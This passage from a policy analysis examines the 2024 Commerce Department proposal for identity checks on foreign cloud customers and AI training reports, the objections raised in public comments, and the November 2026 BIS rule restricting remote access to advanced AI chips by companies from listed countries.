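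A provider with this exemption might ask customers for fewer documents but would monitor their activity more closely. The 1998 "Know Your Customer" proposal drew a quarter of a million comments, partly because it combined identity checks with monitoring of behaviour. The 2024 proposal would let some providers replace much of the identity checking with monitoring.

Section 2 of Trump's order let Commerce take "special measures" if it found that many people in a foreign country were using American cloud services for hacking, or that a particular foreigner had a pattern of doing so. Commerce could ban them from opening accounts or impose conditions. It would have to consult the Treasury, the Defense Department and other agencies, and consider the harm to legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

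Banking law clearly provided the model for these powers as well as for the CIP. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury impose special measures on dealings with foreign countries and banks "of primary money laundering concern". A heading in the 2024 proposal refers to countries and people "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern". Under both, officials must consider whether the country has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States and how much it has helped American investigators. The exemption similarly draws on the identity theft rules that US bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2007, and takes its definition of a "red flag" from them almost word for word.

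Penalties would follow the 1977 sanctions law. The maximum civil fine was $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The Brazilian start-up's order was worth about $144 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the provider could in theory have been fined about $288 million for failing to report it. Wilful violations could lead to a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

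### What Commerce expected it to cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years.

Most of the gap comes from the number of companies. The lower figure of 25 is a core group of American providers, on the assumption that they sell everything directly to customers. For the upper figure, Commerce added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classified as telecommunications resellers in 2020, though it conceded that most of them probably didn't resell cloud services. The category includes phone companies that have never sold computing. It probably also leaves out some cloud resellers, such as web designers who resell server space to clients, so the true number could be higher than 1,837.

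Dividing each total by its number of companies gives an average cost of about $10,800 a year at the low end and $93,500 at the high end. Individual companies' costs would differ widely from these averages, because Amazon and a three-person hosting firm would both need a written programme and a yearly certification. Commerce thought four large providers dominated the market but couldn't tell how many small ones there were.

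The Commerce Department estimated that identifying a customer, verifying their identity and recording the result would take 20 minutes on average. A provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would spend about 33,000 hours on this, roughly the work of 17 full-time employees. Software could do much of the work, but it would then have to detect the forged documents that determined hackers submit.

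At least one of the published calculations is wrong. Commerce estimated the cost to the government at $409,200, assuming 500 notifications, each reviewed by two officials for ten hours apiece at $102.30 an hour. Those figures give $1,023,000. The sum is small, but the mistake is a reason to treat the other estimates with caution.

Commerce put no dollar value on the rule's benefits, because it lacked the data to calculate them and didn't know how many attacks used rented American servers. It argued that cyberattacks were expensive and becoming more frequent, but this doesn't show how many the rule would prevent. The same lack of evidence weakens the case for identity checks at banks. Commerce also left out the costs to foreign resellers, whose number it didn't know.

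### After the AI order's revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He left his own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, in place. In March 2026 a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) extended the national emergency over hacking for another year and listed the orders issued under it. The notice records that Executive Order 14110 was revoked, but does not record a revocation of Executive Order 13984.

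Commerce therefore still had a presidential instruction to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and the power to take special measures, but it no longer had an instruction for the AI training report. The duty to make foreign resellers run their own checks had also come from Biden's order, but Commerce could argue that Trump's order supported it, because that order described resellers as a problem and covered people who sublet computing power. To issue a final rule, Commerce would probably have had to remove the AI report or find another legal basis for it.

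Revoking the order did not by itself withdraw the proposal. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, still listed the status as "processing consultation" and showed no event after comments closed on 29 April 2024. In May, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, part of a collection of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as proposed and not enacted. No final rule or notice of withdrawal could be found as of December 2026. Commerce most likely left the proposal pending, though databases like these can miss a quiet withdrawal. FinCEN, by contrast, announced in October 2026 that it was dropping its two cryptocurrency proposals.

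The 2024 rule was still only a proposal in December 2026, so it did not require American providers to check Dan's identity or report the start-up. The remote access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 did not finalize that proposal. According to National Law Review, it has a separate regulatory number, and WilmerHale explains that BIS based it on a 2018 export control law instead of the emergency powers behind the two executive orders.

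## Privacy and legal objections to the 2024 proposal, and the replies

The Commerce Department had received 522 submissions on its proposed rule by the deadline of 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). In 1999 the FDIC alone received almost 500 times as many about checks on bank customers. Far more people have a bank account than rent a server, which may explain much of the difference.

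Most of the arguments below come from submissions that organisations published on their own websites. These submissions aren't a representative sample, because a trade association is much more likely to publish a comment than a private citizen or a small hosting firm. The sample includes no individuals, and Microsoft is the only cloud company in it that filed on its own behalf.

The critics mostly accepted that foreign hackers were misusing American servers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group in Washington, supported Commerce's aim. ITIF, a technology think tank, also supported the aim but predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The proposal had fewer supporters than critics. Supporters included researchers at Georgetown University and the Center for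 AI Policy, an AI safety group that offered to help Commerce write effective rules in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024).

### Questioning everyone to find the foreigners

The i2Coalition, the trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that anyone on the internet might be foreign, so a provider would have to verify everybody. To see what this could mean for Americans, CDT looked at the documents that US employers inspect before hiring someone. A passport or green card proves citizenship or permanent residence, and a birth certificate possibly does, but a driving licence doesn't because foreign visitors can get one. On this reasoning, Dan, the hobbyist in Ohio, might have to send his passport to rent a $6 server. CDT expected many providers to keep a copy, since Commerce could audit them and penalise any that couldn't show they had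 checked.

CDT describes a "US person" as a citizen or permanent resident, but the proposed rule also includes anyone located in the United States. A provider could therefore accept evidence that a customer lives in Ohio, and a driving licence is fairly good evidence of that. This weakens CDT's objection but doesn't remove it, because a foreigner can easily pretend to be there.

The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) is a group of company executives that advises the president. A working draft of its *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) found that companies can't quickly and accurately tell foreign users from domestic ones, because foreign hackers often disguise their activity as American. It warned that extra requirements aimed at foreigners would give these hackers another reason to do this.

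Commerce answered that checks could be "risk-based", so a provider could ask less of someone like Dan. The i2Coalition replied that, under the rule, a provider could not be sure a light check would be enough. With fines of up to $250,000 for each violation, a careful provider would ask for more. The coalition wanted "safe harbours", meaning set steps that would protect a provider from penalties if it followed them.

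The Commerce Department could easily have written a safe harbour for cheap servers, but a hacker with a stolen American card would pass the same light check as a real American customer. However the rule is worded, the less providers ask of customers who claim to be American, the more reason foreign customers have to make that claim falsely.

The i2Coalition also doubted that the 1977 sanctions law lets Commerce regulate deals between American providers and American customers, because the law applies only to property in which a foreigner has an interest. Commerce could reply that it can't use its power over foreign customers unless providers have some way of finding them. That reply would better justify asking customers a question or two when they sign up than demanding their passports.

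### Records that others might use

Under the proposal, providers would have kept far more information about foreign customers. If a designer in Toronto rented a server for five years and logged in once a day, her provider would collect about 1,800 records of when she connected and from which IP address. It would keep them, along with her name, home address and payment details, for two years after she closed the account. CDT thought this was disproportionate because the rule would apply to every foreign customer, however unlikely they were to attack anyone. It also pointed out that storing these records would make providers a target for some of the attacks the rule was supposed to prevent.

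*GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, adds that governments would probably order providers to hand over the data. The Supreme Court's 2026 *Chatrie* decision, which gave some location records constitutional protection, would probably not help the designer, because the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners who live abroad.

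The best reply is that providers already hold much of this information. A customer who pays by card gives her name and billing address, and the provider's computers record her connections. Commerce had also dropped national identification numbers from its list and limited which employees could see the records. For many customers, the rule would mainly have added verification and longer storage.

The Center for Democracy and Technology proposed that providers destroy Americans' documents soon after checking them, and keep fewer details about foreigners for less time. A provider could, for example, record that it saw a passport on 3 May and then delete the scan. An auditor would have less evidence to inspect, but could test the procedure by applying for an account with a false document.

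Deletion also limits new uses of old records, which Finney worried about with every database. Other possible uses were already under discussion. According to the i2Coalition, the Motion Picture Association had argued in 2022 that the definition of IaaS covered web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment services. The film studios were presumably more concerned about piracy than about foreign hackers. NSTAC considered whether cloud companies should send the government suspicious activity reports, as banks do, and decided that the idea needed more study. Commerce proposed neither idea, but both came up before providers had collected any records under the rule.

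### The Stored Communications Act

Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, raised a separate objection to the AI training reports. They argued that providers could not give Commerce these reports without violating the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect the information that computer and communications companies hold about their customers. Richard Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Robert Litt had been the chief lawyer for the US director of national intelligence.

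The Act applies to any company that offers "computer storage or processing services" to the public. Commerce's definition of IaaS also begins with processing and storage, so most cloud providers would be subject to both the Act and the proposed rule. If the start-up in São Paulo signed a contract to train a large model, the rule would give the provider 15 days to send the government the start-up's name, address and payment details. The Act would forbid the provider from sending them unless officials first obtained a subpoena, court order or warrant, or an exception applied.

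The exceptions are narrow. A provider may disclose information if the customer consents, or to prevent an imminent death or serious injury. Commerce was relying on a national emergency, but Congress made no exception for emergencies that a president declares. An executive order or regulation can't override an act of Congress. The 1977 sanctions law is an act of Congress, but courts ordinarily don't let an older, general law override a newer, specific one. Salgado and Litt added that Commerce didn't acknowledge the conflict in its proposal.

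The software trade associations SIIA (2024) and BSA, the Global Network Initiative and the US-China Business Council were among the groups that raised the same objection, though their other concerns differed. CDT agreed with them about the reports but accepted that the Act allowed the identity checks, because a provider that only keeps records discloses nothing.

CDT pointed out that the government could still get customer details lawfully, using a subpoena in a criminal investigation or a national security letter in a case involving terrorism or spying. These tools work when officials already know of a customer and suspect them, but Commerce wanted the reports so that it would learn about training runs it didn't know about.

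Commerce might have been able to rely on customers' consent, since a provider could refuse to rent out 10,000 chips unless the customer agreed to the report. CDT wrote that the consent exception did not apply but didn't explain why. A court might well doubt that a customer had really consented if the government made every provider require consent.

Commerce could also have required the customer to file the report, with the provider supplying chips only after seeing proof. The Act's limits on disclosure apply to providers, so they wouldn't have stopped customers from reporting on themselves. Heim and Egan's idea of collecting total compute sales by region would probably have been lawful too, since such totals wouldn't identify anyone.

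### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. CDT said that Commerce's retention period conflicted with this requirement. A provider might reply that the GDPR allows companies to keep data when the law requires it, as European banks do after identity checks. But that justification covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state. An American provider would need another justification, such as its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, and European regulators might not accept that for every customer who rents a small server.

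People who briefed NSTAC were more worried about politics. In 2020 the EU's highest court had struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because of American surveillance practices. A replacement took effect only in July 2023. European officials had also objected to a 2018 US law requiring American providers to hand over data even if they store it abroad. The briefers feared that Europeans would see checks on foreign customers as more surveillance and as discrimination against them.

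One briefer disagreed, saying that overseas customers hadn't complained about American banks' identity checks because banks abroad must carry out similar ones. NSTAC answered that no comparable system existed for internet companies outside the United States. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, recommends working with allies on common requirements. Common requirements would remove much of the complaint about discrimination, though Europe would have to want the checks too.

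### Journalists, dissidents and researchers

Suppose a journalist in Minsk publishes under a pen name on a rented American server. Under the proposed rule, her readers still wouldn't know who she was, but her provider would. That may be acceptable to someone who trusts the provider. The government of Belarus can't simply serve an American company with an order, and the rule would not have required the company to send her name to anyone.

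One of NSTAC's briefers thought that people living under authoritarian governments would be reluctant to identify themselves in case their own security services found out, which could happen through a hacker or a bribed employee. A journalist in that position can't estimate the chance of this and could go to prison if she guesses wrong, so she might still stay away. The i2Coalition added that a provider might have to refuse service to anyone it couldn't verify. The people most afraid of giving their names are also likely to be hard to verify.

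The rule would most affect people who don't already pay in their own name. If the journalist uses her own bank card, her provider already knows who she is. If a friend abroad pays for her, or she pays in cryptocurrency, the check would end her anonymity. CDT also worried about American journalists and dissidents, because their providers might keep copies of their documents. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* treats the checks as a threat to online free speech in general.

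Security researchers are in a better position. A researcher who rents a server to observe a criminal gang has to hide her identity from the gang but usually not from the hosting company, so the check would do her little harm unless the company's records leaked.

Much of the concern was about virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a person's traffic and route it through another computer. People under repressive governments use them to avoid being watched. Commerce had said that the rule covered "proxy services" but had not defined the term. The i2Coalition argued that VPNs fell outside the definition of IaaS, because customers can choose a server's location but can't run their own software on it. Commerce could have protected many vulnerable users by explicitly excluding VPNs, but this would also have helped some foreign hackers, who use VPNs and other tools to appear American, according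 to NSTAC's briefers.

### False identities and the missing evidence

Critics thought an identity check would least hinder the hackers Commerce most wanted to stop, those working for foreign governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) describes the rule as "a mere inconvenience" to such hackers. They could pay an American to open an account, or use a made-up American identity and connect from a US address.

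Hackers could also take over an account that someone else had opened honestly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a busy criminal market in stolen logins for cloud accounts, including many accounts that their owners no longer use. A check at sign-up can't catch this, because the real owner has already passed it. Several of the people who briefed NSTAC thought identity rules would do more harm than good, partly because hackers would pay more for stolen identities, so thieves would steal more of them.

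CSET thought well-designed checks would help providers spot potentially malicious customers. Some government officials told NSTAC that standard records would make threats easier to monitor. Defenders of identity checks at banks argue similarly that the checks stop amateurs and leave a trail for investigators. Even a false name can help them if the same hacker uses it for several accounts.

Nobody showed NSTAC a study that measured whether checking hosting customers reduces abuse. One government official admitted having no data on whether such a rule would be useful. Some people from the financial industry thought their own checks had limited value, and the committee couldn't get data to compare banks with cloud providers. The i2Coalition found no such evidence in Commerce's public record either.

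NSTAC nevertheless judged, based on briefings, that the checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers, and it kept that conclusion in its final report. NSTAC's members came from industry, and the White House had asked them what companies could do voluntarily, so they were likely to be sceptical of a compulsory scheme. Their reasons were plausible but don't show how many of the less capable hackers the checks would have stopped.

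One NSTAC briefer's company had already been required to check customers' identities in another country, and it lost business there because customers didn't want to supply the information. The company could have tested whether the checks reduced abuse of its servers by comparing how often it happened before and after they began, but NSTAC mentions only the lost business.

The Institute for Security and Technology wanted the proposed exemption for providers with good abuse-prevention programmes to be the normal route, and thought such programmes would work best if providers ran them jointly. It asked Commerce to specify the minimum contents of a programme, allow time to build one, and give providers a chance to fix problems before losing their exemption. These programmes can detect stolen accounts, which identity checks can't. But the i2Coalition pointed out that Commerce's list of warning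 signs included suspicious identity evidence, which a provider can notice only if it collects such evidence.

Business groups disagreed about how much of the plan to keep. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order. Microsoft, whose president had called for customer checks in 2023, wanted narrower ones and asked the Commerce Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024).

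### Customers who go elsewhere

A customer who dislikes the identity checks can rent a small server in another country within minutes. CDT warned that such moves would hurt American companies and might leave customers with less secure services. People who briefed NSTAC thought Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei would benefit most, especially in poorer countries where buyers worry less about Chinese data collection.

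Some of the customers who left would be hackers, who would lose an advantage by moving. They rent American servers partly because their traffic then looks domestic, which makes it harder for defenders to block and for the government to watch. NSTAC's draft notes that a move abroad would create difficulties for US agencies that rely on domestic court orders and opportunities for those that collect intelligence overseas. Losing hackers to foreign providers could therefore be a partial success, but losing law-abiding customers would have no such benefit. Commerce had no estimate of how many of each would leave.

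Moving a large training run was much harder in 2024, because few companies anywhere could supply 10,000 advanced chips at once. That advantage could shrink as foreign data centres grow. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, written for an earlier consultation on whether to restrict Chinese companies' cloud access, raises the same concern as Heim and Egan, that customers would move to foreign suppliers. CSET added that any restriction would depend heavily on how well providers could identify customers trying to hide.

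### The cost to small providers

Commerce expected each 20-minute check to cost $39. The i2Coalition compared this with a 2022 survey in which global banks reported that each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Nearly all the banks had at least 500 employees on the work, and most conducted 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. A global bank opens far more ordinary accounts than that, so these were presumably reviews of companies with complicated ownership. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the cost of checking Dan, though a better one for the start-up in São Paulo.

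Checking Dan would be expensive even at Commerce's price of $39, which is more than six months' rent on his server. The start-up's order was worth about $144 million, so a $4,500 review would add about 0.003 percent to the cost.

Small hosting companies would also have to pay to set up a system for identity checks. One i2Coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. A host with 5,000 customers who each pay $6 a month takes in $360,000 a year, so $1 million is almost three years of its revenue. The $1 million figure is a single estimate from a group that opposed the rule, and a host might pay less by buying a ready-made service. But Commerce's estimate of 330 hours a year per provider didn't include the work of rebuilding a sign-up system.

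The number of businesses affected could also be much higher than Commerce thought. The i2Coalition considered the census category for hosting and data processing a better match than the one for telecommunications resellers. That category contains more than 17,000 businesses, compared with Commerce's upper estimate of 1,837. A small reseller could in principle rely on its supplier's identity checks, but might then have to show its customer list to a larger company that could take those customers away.

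Exempting small firms would solve the cost problem but create a security risk. NSTAC heard that hackers target resellers because their security is often weaker than that of the companies whose services they resell, and an exemption would cover some of these resellers. NSTAC suggested finding resources to help smaller providers adopt good practices, but Commerce's proposal contained no funding for this.

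### What a high compute threshold would change

In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), which represents technology and communications companies, several trade associations asked Commerce to split the rule in two. BSA also suggested separating the measures against hackers from the AI reports because the two had different goals. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so the identity checks had to cover nearly every customer. Somebody training a very large model has to rent thousands of chips, usually after talking to a salesperson.

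The table compares the two halves and shows what would happen if the whole rule applied only to customers who used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in Biden's AI order.

| Objection | Identity checks on ordinary accounts | Reports on very large training runs | Does a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers must question everyone | Affects every customer | Affects few customers, whom providers mostly know | Yes |
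| Thieves or officials may misuse records | Files on huge numbers of people | Few files, but valuable ones | Partly |
| Stored Communications Act | No conflict in keeping records | Direct conflict | No |
| European privacy law | Protects each individual customer | Mostly concerns companies, though their owners are individuals | Mostly |
| Harm to journalists and dissidents | Serious | Negligible | Yes |
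| False identities and front companies | Cheap to arrange | Harder to arrange, but worth more effort | No |
| Customers move abroad | Easy | Difficult in 2024 | Partly |
| Cost to small providers | Heavy | Small, since few of them rent out so many chips | Yes |

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold answers the main privacy objections because it exempts ordinary customers. But it also exempts almost all the hackers targeted by Trump's 2021 order, because they rent less computing than that. Commerce could therefore have used a threshold to answer the objections to the AI reports, but applying one to the identity checks would have meant abandoning their original purpose.

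The published proposal set no numerical threshold for the AI reports. CDT noted that the uses it listed included spreading disinformation, which almost any model that generates text or images could be used for. CSET recommended a compute threshold that Commerce would adjust over time. Commerce planned to publish its technical conditions later as "interpretive rules", which an agency can issue without asking for public comment. The i2Coalition argued that courts allow this only when the rules explain an existing duty, and that setting a number that determines who must report creates a new one. Commerce could have avoided the dispute by including a number in the proposal and asking for comments on it.

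A threshold would also have helped with the complaint that providers can't see what customers run on their machines. Commerce could have required a report whenever a foreign customer was billed for enough chip-hours, whatever the customer used them for. The i2Coalition preferred to let providers rely on a customer's signed statement about its model, which is cheaper but would not stop a customer willing to lie.

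Neither approach would give the provider the start-up's history of security breaches, which the Commerce Department also wanted. The US-China Business Council thought customers were "extremely unlikely" to hand over such confidential information. A shorter report giving only the customer's identity and the size of the order would have avoided this problem, but the Stored Communications Act would still have been an obstacle.

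In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the AI reports. Those reports were the half of the proposal that a threshold could have improved most.

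## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

Under the 2024 proposal, the US government would have learned which foreign customers were training large models on American clouds, but those customers would not have needed permission. Chinese companies could therefore have kept renting chips that export controls stopped them from buying.

They could do this because export law treated renting out a computer differently from shipping one. A supplier that ships a chip to Shanghai exports it, but no controlled item crosses a border if the chip stays in Osaka and someone in Shanghai logs in to use it. In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale describes this advice as widely cited.

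BIS began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The university bought it through a Chinese intermediary, and Reuters noted that US rules covered exports of chips but not access to them through the cloud. At $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the money would have paid for one server with eight H100s for about a month, which is far too little to train a leading model.

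Trade figures suggest that the gap mattered on a larger scale. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, and data centres there rented capacity to Chinese companies. But smugglers probably sent some of the chips on to China, so the import totals don't measure how much capacity Chinese companies rented.

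BIS later relaxed the sales restrictions slightly. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register let exporters apply to sell H200-class chips to China if their shipments there were no more than half of what they supplied for use in the United States.

### The Diffusion Rule and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS had tried a much broader approach in the last week of Biden's presidency. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It exempted orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips by the White House's count. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced AI models. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

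They never had to, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In new guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. It also warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rentals seemed to remain lawful.

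A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over rentals by extending the 2018 export control law to foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other technology through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but WilmerHale wrote on 18 November that it had not become law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it if the Senate doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

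The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead without the Act. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, and formally removed the Diffusion Rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By contrast, bank customers in 1999 and cloud companies in 2024 could object before they had any new duties.

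In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. (The government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.) In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes BIS's statement as evidence that government departments disagreed about issuing the rule.

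Export regulations already contained their own "know your customer" guidance, so the Treasury's involvement doesn't prove that the drafters copied the bank identity rules, which the Treasury also runs. Under the new rule, suppliers are to pass the export guidance on to the companies that receive their chips, according to National Law Review.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The rule applies when a data centre gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". BIS calculates a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's claimed speed. It takes the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, doubles it because each step is two operations, and multiplies the result by the numbers' length in bits. An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832.

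Each H100 counts for 15,832 toward the threshold of 12,000,000, so 758 of them would cross it. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also cross it, as would five racks of 72 B200s each.

If each of the 758 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, together they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷. Over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer would need about ten years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP in Biden's AI order. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $13 million a year to rent. The rule that Heim and colleagues suggested for fast clusters would have applied only to clusters with at least about ten times as many chips.

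The threshold measures the capacity available to a company, even if the company doesn't use it all. Regulators therefore don't have to decide when to reset a running total, which was a problem with counting FLOP. But the threshold appears to have no minimum period, so renting 800 H100s for a week could count as much as renting them for a year.

### Which customers count?

The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. WilmerHale's description suggests that BIS adds together the access that all such companies have at a data centre.

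Suppose a Japanese data centre company orders more H100s from an American supplier. It plans to rent capacity to these customers:

| Customer | H100s | Does its access count? |
|---|---|---|
| A games company in Shenzhen | 350 | Yes, its headquarters are in China |
| A Singapore company owned by a group in Beijing | 250 | Yes, its ultimate parent is in China |
| A Finnish start-up training a model for a company in Shanghai | 100 | Yes, because the work is for a Chinese company |
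| A Canadian company owned by a man who lives in Beijing | 100 | Unclear |
| A Chinese doctoral student in Osaka | 1 | No, because she isn't a company |

The first three customers have 700 chips between them, or about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Adding the Canadian company brings the total to about 12.7 million, so the supplier needs a licence.

Law firms describe the test for such a company differently. The licence requirement refers to where a company's headquarters or ultimate parent is, and the Canadian company has no parent. But BIS also expects data centres to check whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may consider control as well as ownership when identifying an ultimate parent. Jones Day describes the requirement itself as covering companies that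 individuals in China own or control. A cautious supplier would probably apply for a licence.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS reads the word "for" to cover a customer that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or provides models to one. This would include a French developer that sells a finished model to a bank in Shanghai. Read literally, the wording might count all the computing the developer rents towards the threshold, though the bank uses only a small part of it. BIS probably wants to stop Chinese companies from commissioning models through intermediaries, but its wording also covers ordinary software sales.

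BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so a data centre company can't stay below the threshold simply by dividing its Chinese customers between two buildings. Sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if only a digital connection joins them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves customers from listed countries.

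Customers who split their work between unrelated suppliers are harder to catch, as under Egan and Heim's scheme. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three data centres, and each would provide only 11.1 million TPP. If the company connected the clusters to train one model, BIS might treat the sites as linked, but if it ran separate experiments on each cluster, the rule probably wouldn't apply.

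### Questions the seller has to ask

The American supplier in the example deals with the Japanese company and may never have heard of its customers. BIS still expects the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks, including those on ownership and control, and to be able to show it to officials. National Law Review describes the supplier's checks as "two layers deep". A bank that opens an account for a company has to identify its beneficial owners, but it doesn't normally have to collect evidence about everyone the company sells to.

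A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge", in the same broad sense as in the 2024 proposal, that the data centre will exceed the threshold. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier has this knowledge unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that wants to protect its customers' privacy may therefore be unable to buy chips without a licence. Because its supplier needs this information, the Japanese company has a reason to question its customers even without an American law ordering it to.

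The rule is vulnerable to false answers. If a customer hides its Chinese owner from the data centre, the supplier will receive records that look complete. The supplier can then honestly say it didn't know, and the chips will still serve a Chinese company. The presumption discourages data centres from refusing to answer, but it doesn't make their answers easier to verify. As with banks, it may also encourage companies to turn away harmless customers, such as a small firm with one investor in Beijing.

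If the supplier doesn't need a licence, it must tell the data centre that one will be required if use of the chips for covered companies later exceeds the threshold. If the Japanese company signs another Chinese customer a year after delivery and crosses the threshold, it must apply to BIS itself. WilmerHale points out that the requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, even if they had no part in importing them.

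Data centres that were already above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

BIS exempted computing for "commercial recommender systems", the tools that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The exemption requires that the data centre use the chips for nothing else, that the system not generate new content, and that the exporter report the arrangement. But a Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s to recommend shoes and use them at night to train a language model. The data centre might not notice, because it normally can't see a customer's code.

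### Chips inside the United States

The rule covers chip exports and transfers of chips within a foreign country. National Law Review therefore concludes that it doesn't apply to computing rented from a data centre in the United States. A company in Shenzhen that needs a licence to access 2,000 H100s in Osaka would not need one under this rule to access the same chips in Texas.

This exception undermines the rule if it is meant to keep Chinese companies from training powerful models at all. It makes more sense if the aim is to keep the work where American officials can investigate it, since they can serve a Texas company with a court order. But BIS justifies the rule mainly by the danger that advanced models could help foreign governments develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and a model trained in Texas would be just as dangerous.

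The 2024 proposal applied to American providers wherever their foreign customers were, so it would have covered much of what this rule leaves out. It would not have covered most foreign companies' data centres, which are this rule's main target.

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify foreign hackers and learn about large training runs | Restrict companies from listed countries |
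| Providers affected | American providers and their resellers | Data centres outside the United States that use controlled chips |
| Customers affected | Foreign people and companies from anywhere | Companies with headquarters or a parent in a listed country |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks | More than 12 million TPP |
| Main questions | Name, address, payment, contact details and IP addresses | Headquarters, ownership and control |
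| Can officials prevent the work? | Not through the training report | Yes, by refusing a licence |

The difference is large for individuals. Under this rule, the journalist in Minsk could still rent a small server without giving her name, even though Belarus is on the list, because she isn't a company and her server doesn't contain advanced AI chips. The 2026 rule mainly affects people who own or control companies, and it requires information about them because of where they live.

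Far more companies will still face questions than will need a licence, because a data centre can't calculate how much capacity it provides to Chinese companies until it knows which of its customers are Chinese. Egan and Heim could promise that a customer below their threshold would avoid a detailed check. BIS's threshold only decides when a licence is necessary, so even a company renting ten chips may have to explain who owns it.

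### Can BIS regulate a rental?

WilmerHale doubts that Congress gave BIS the power to impose every part of the rule. The strength of this objection depends on when the chips leave the United States and when the Chinese customer signs up.

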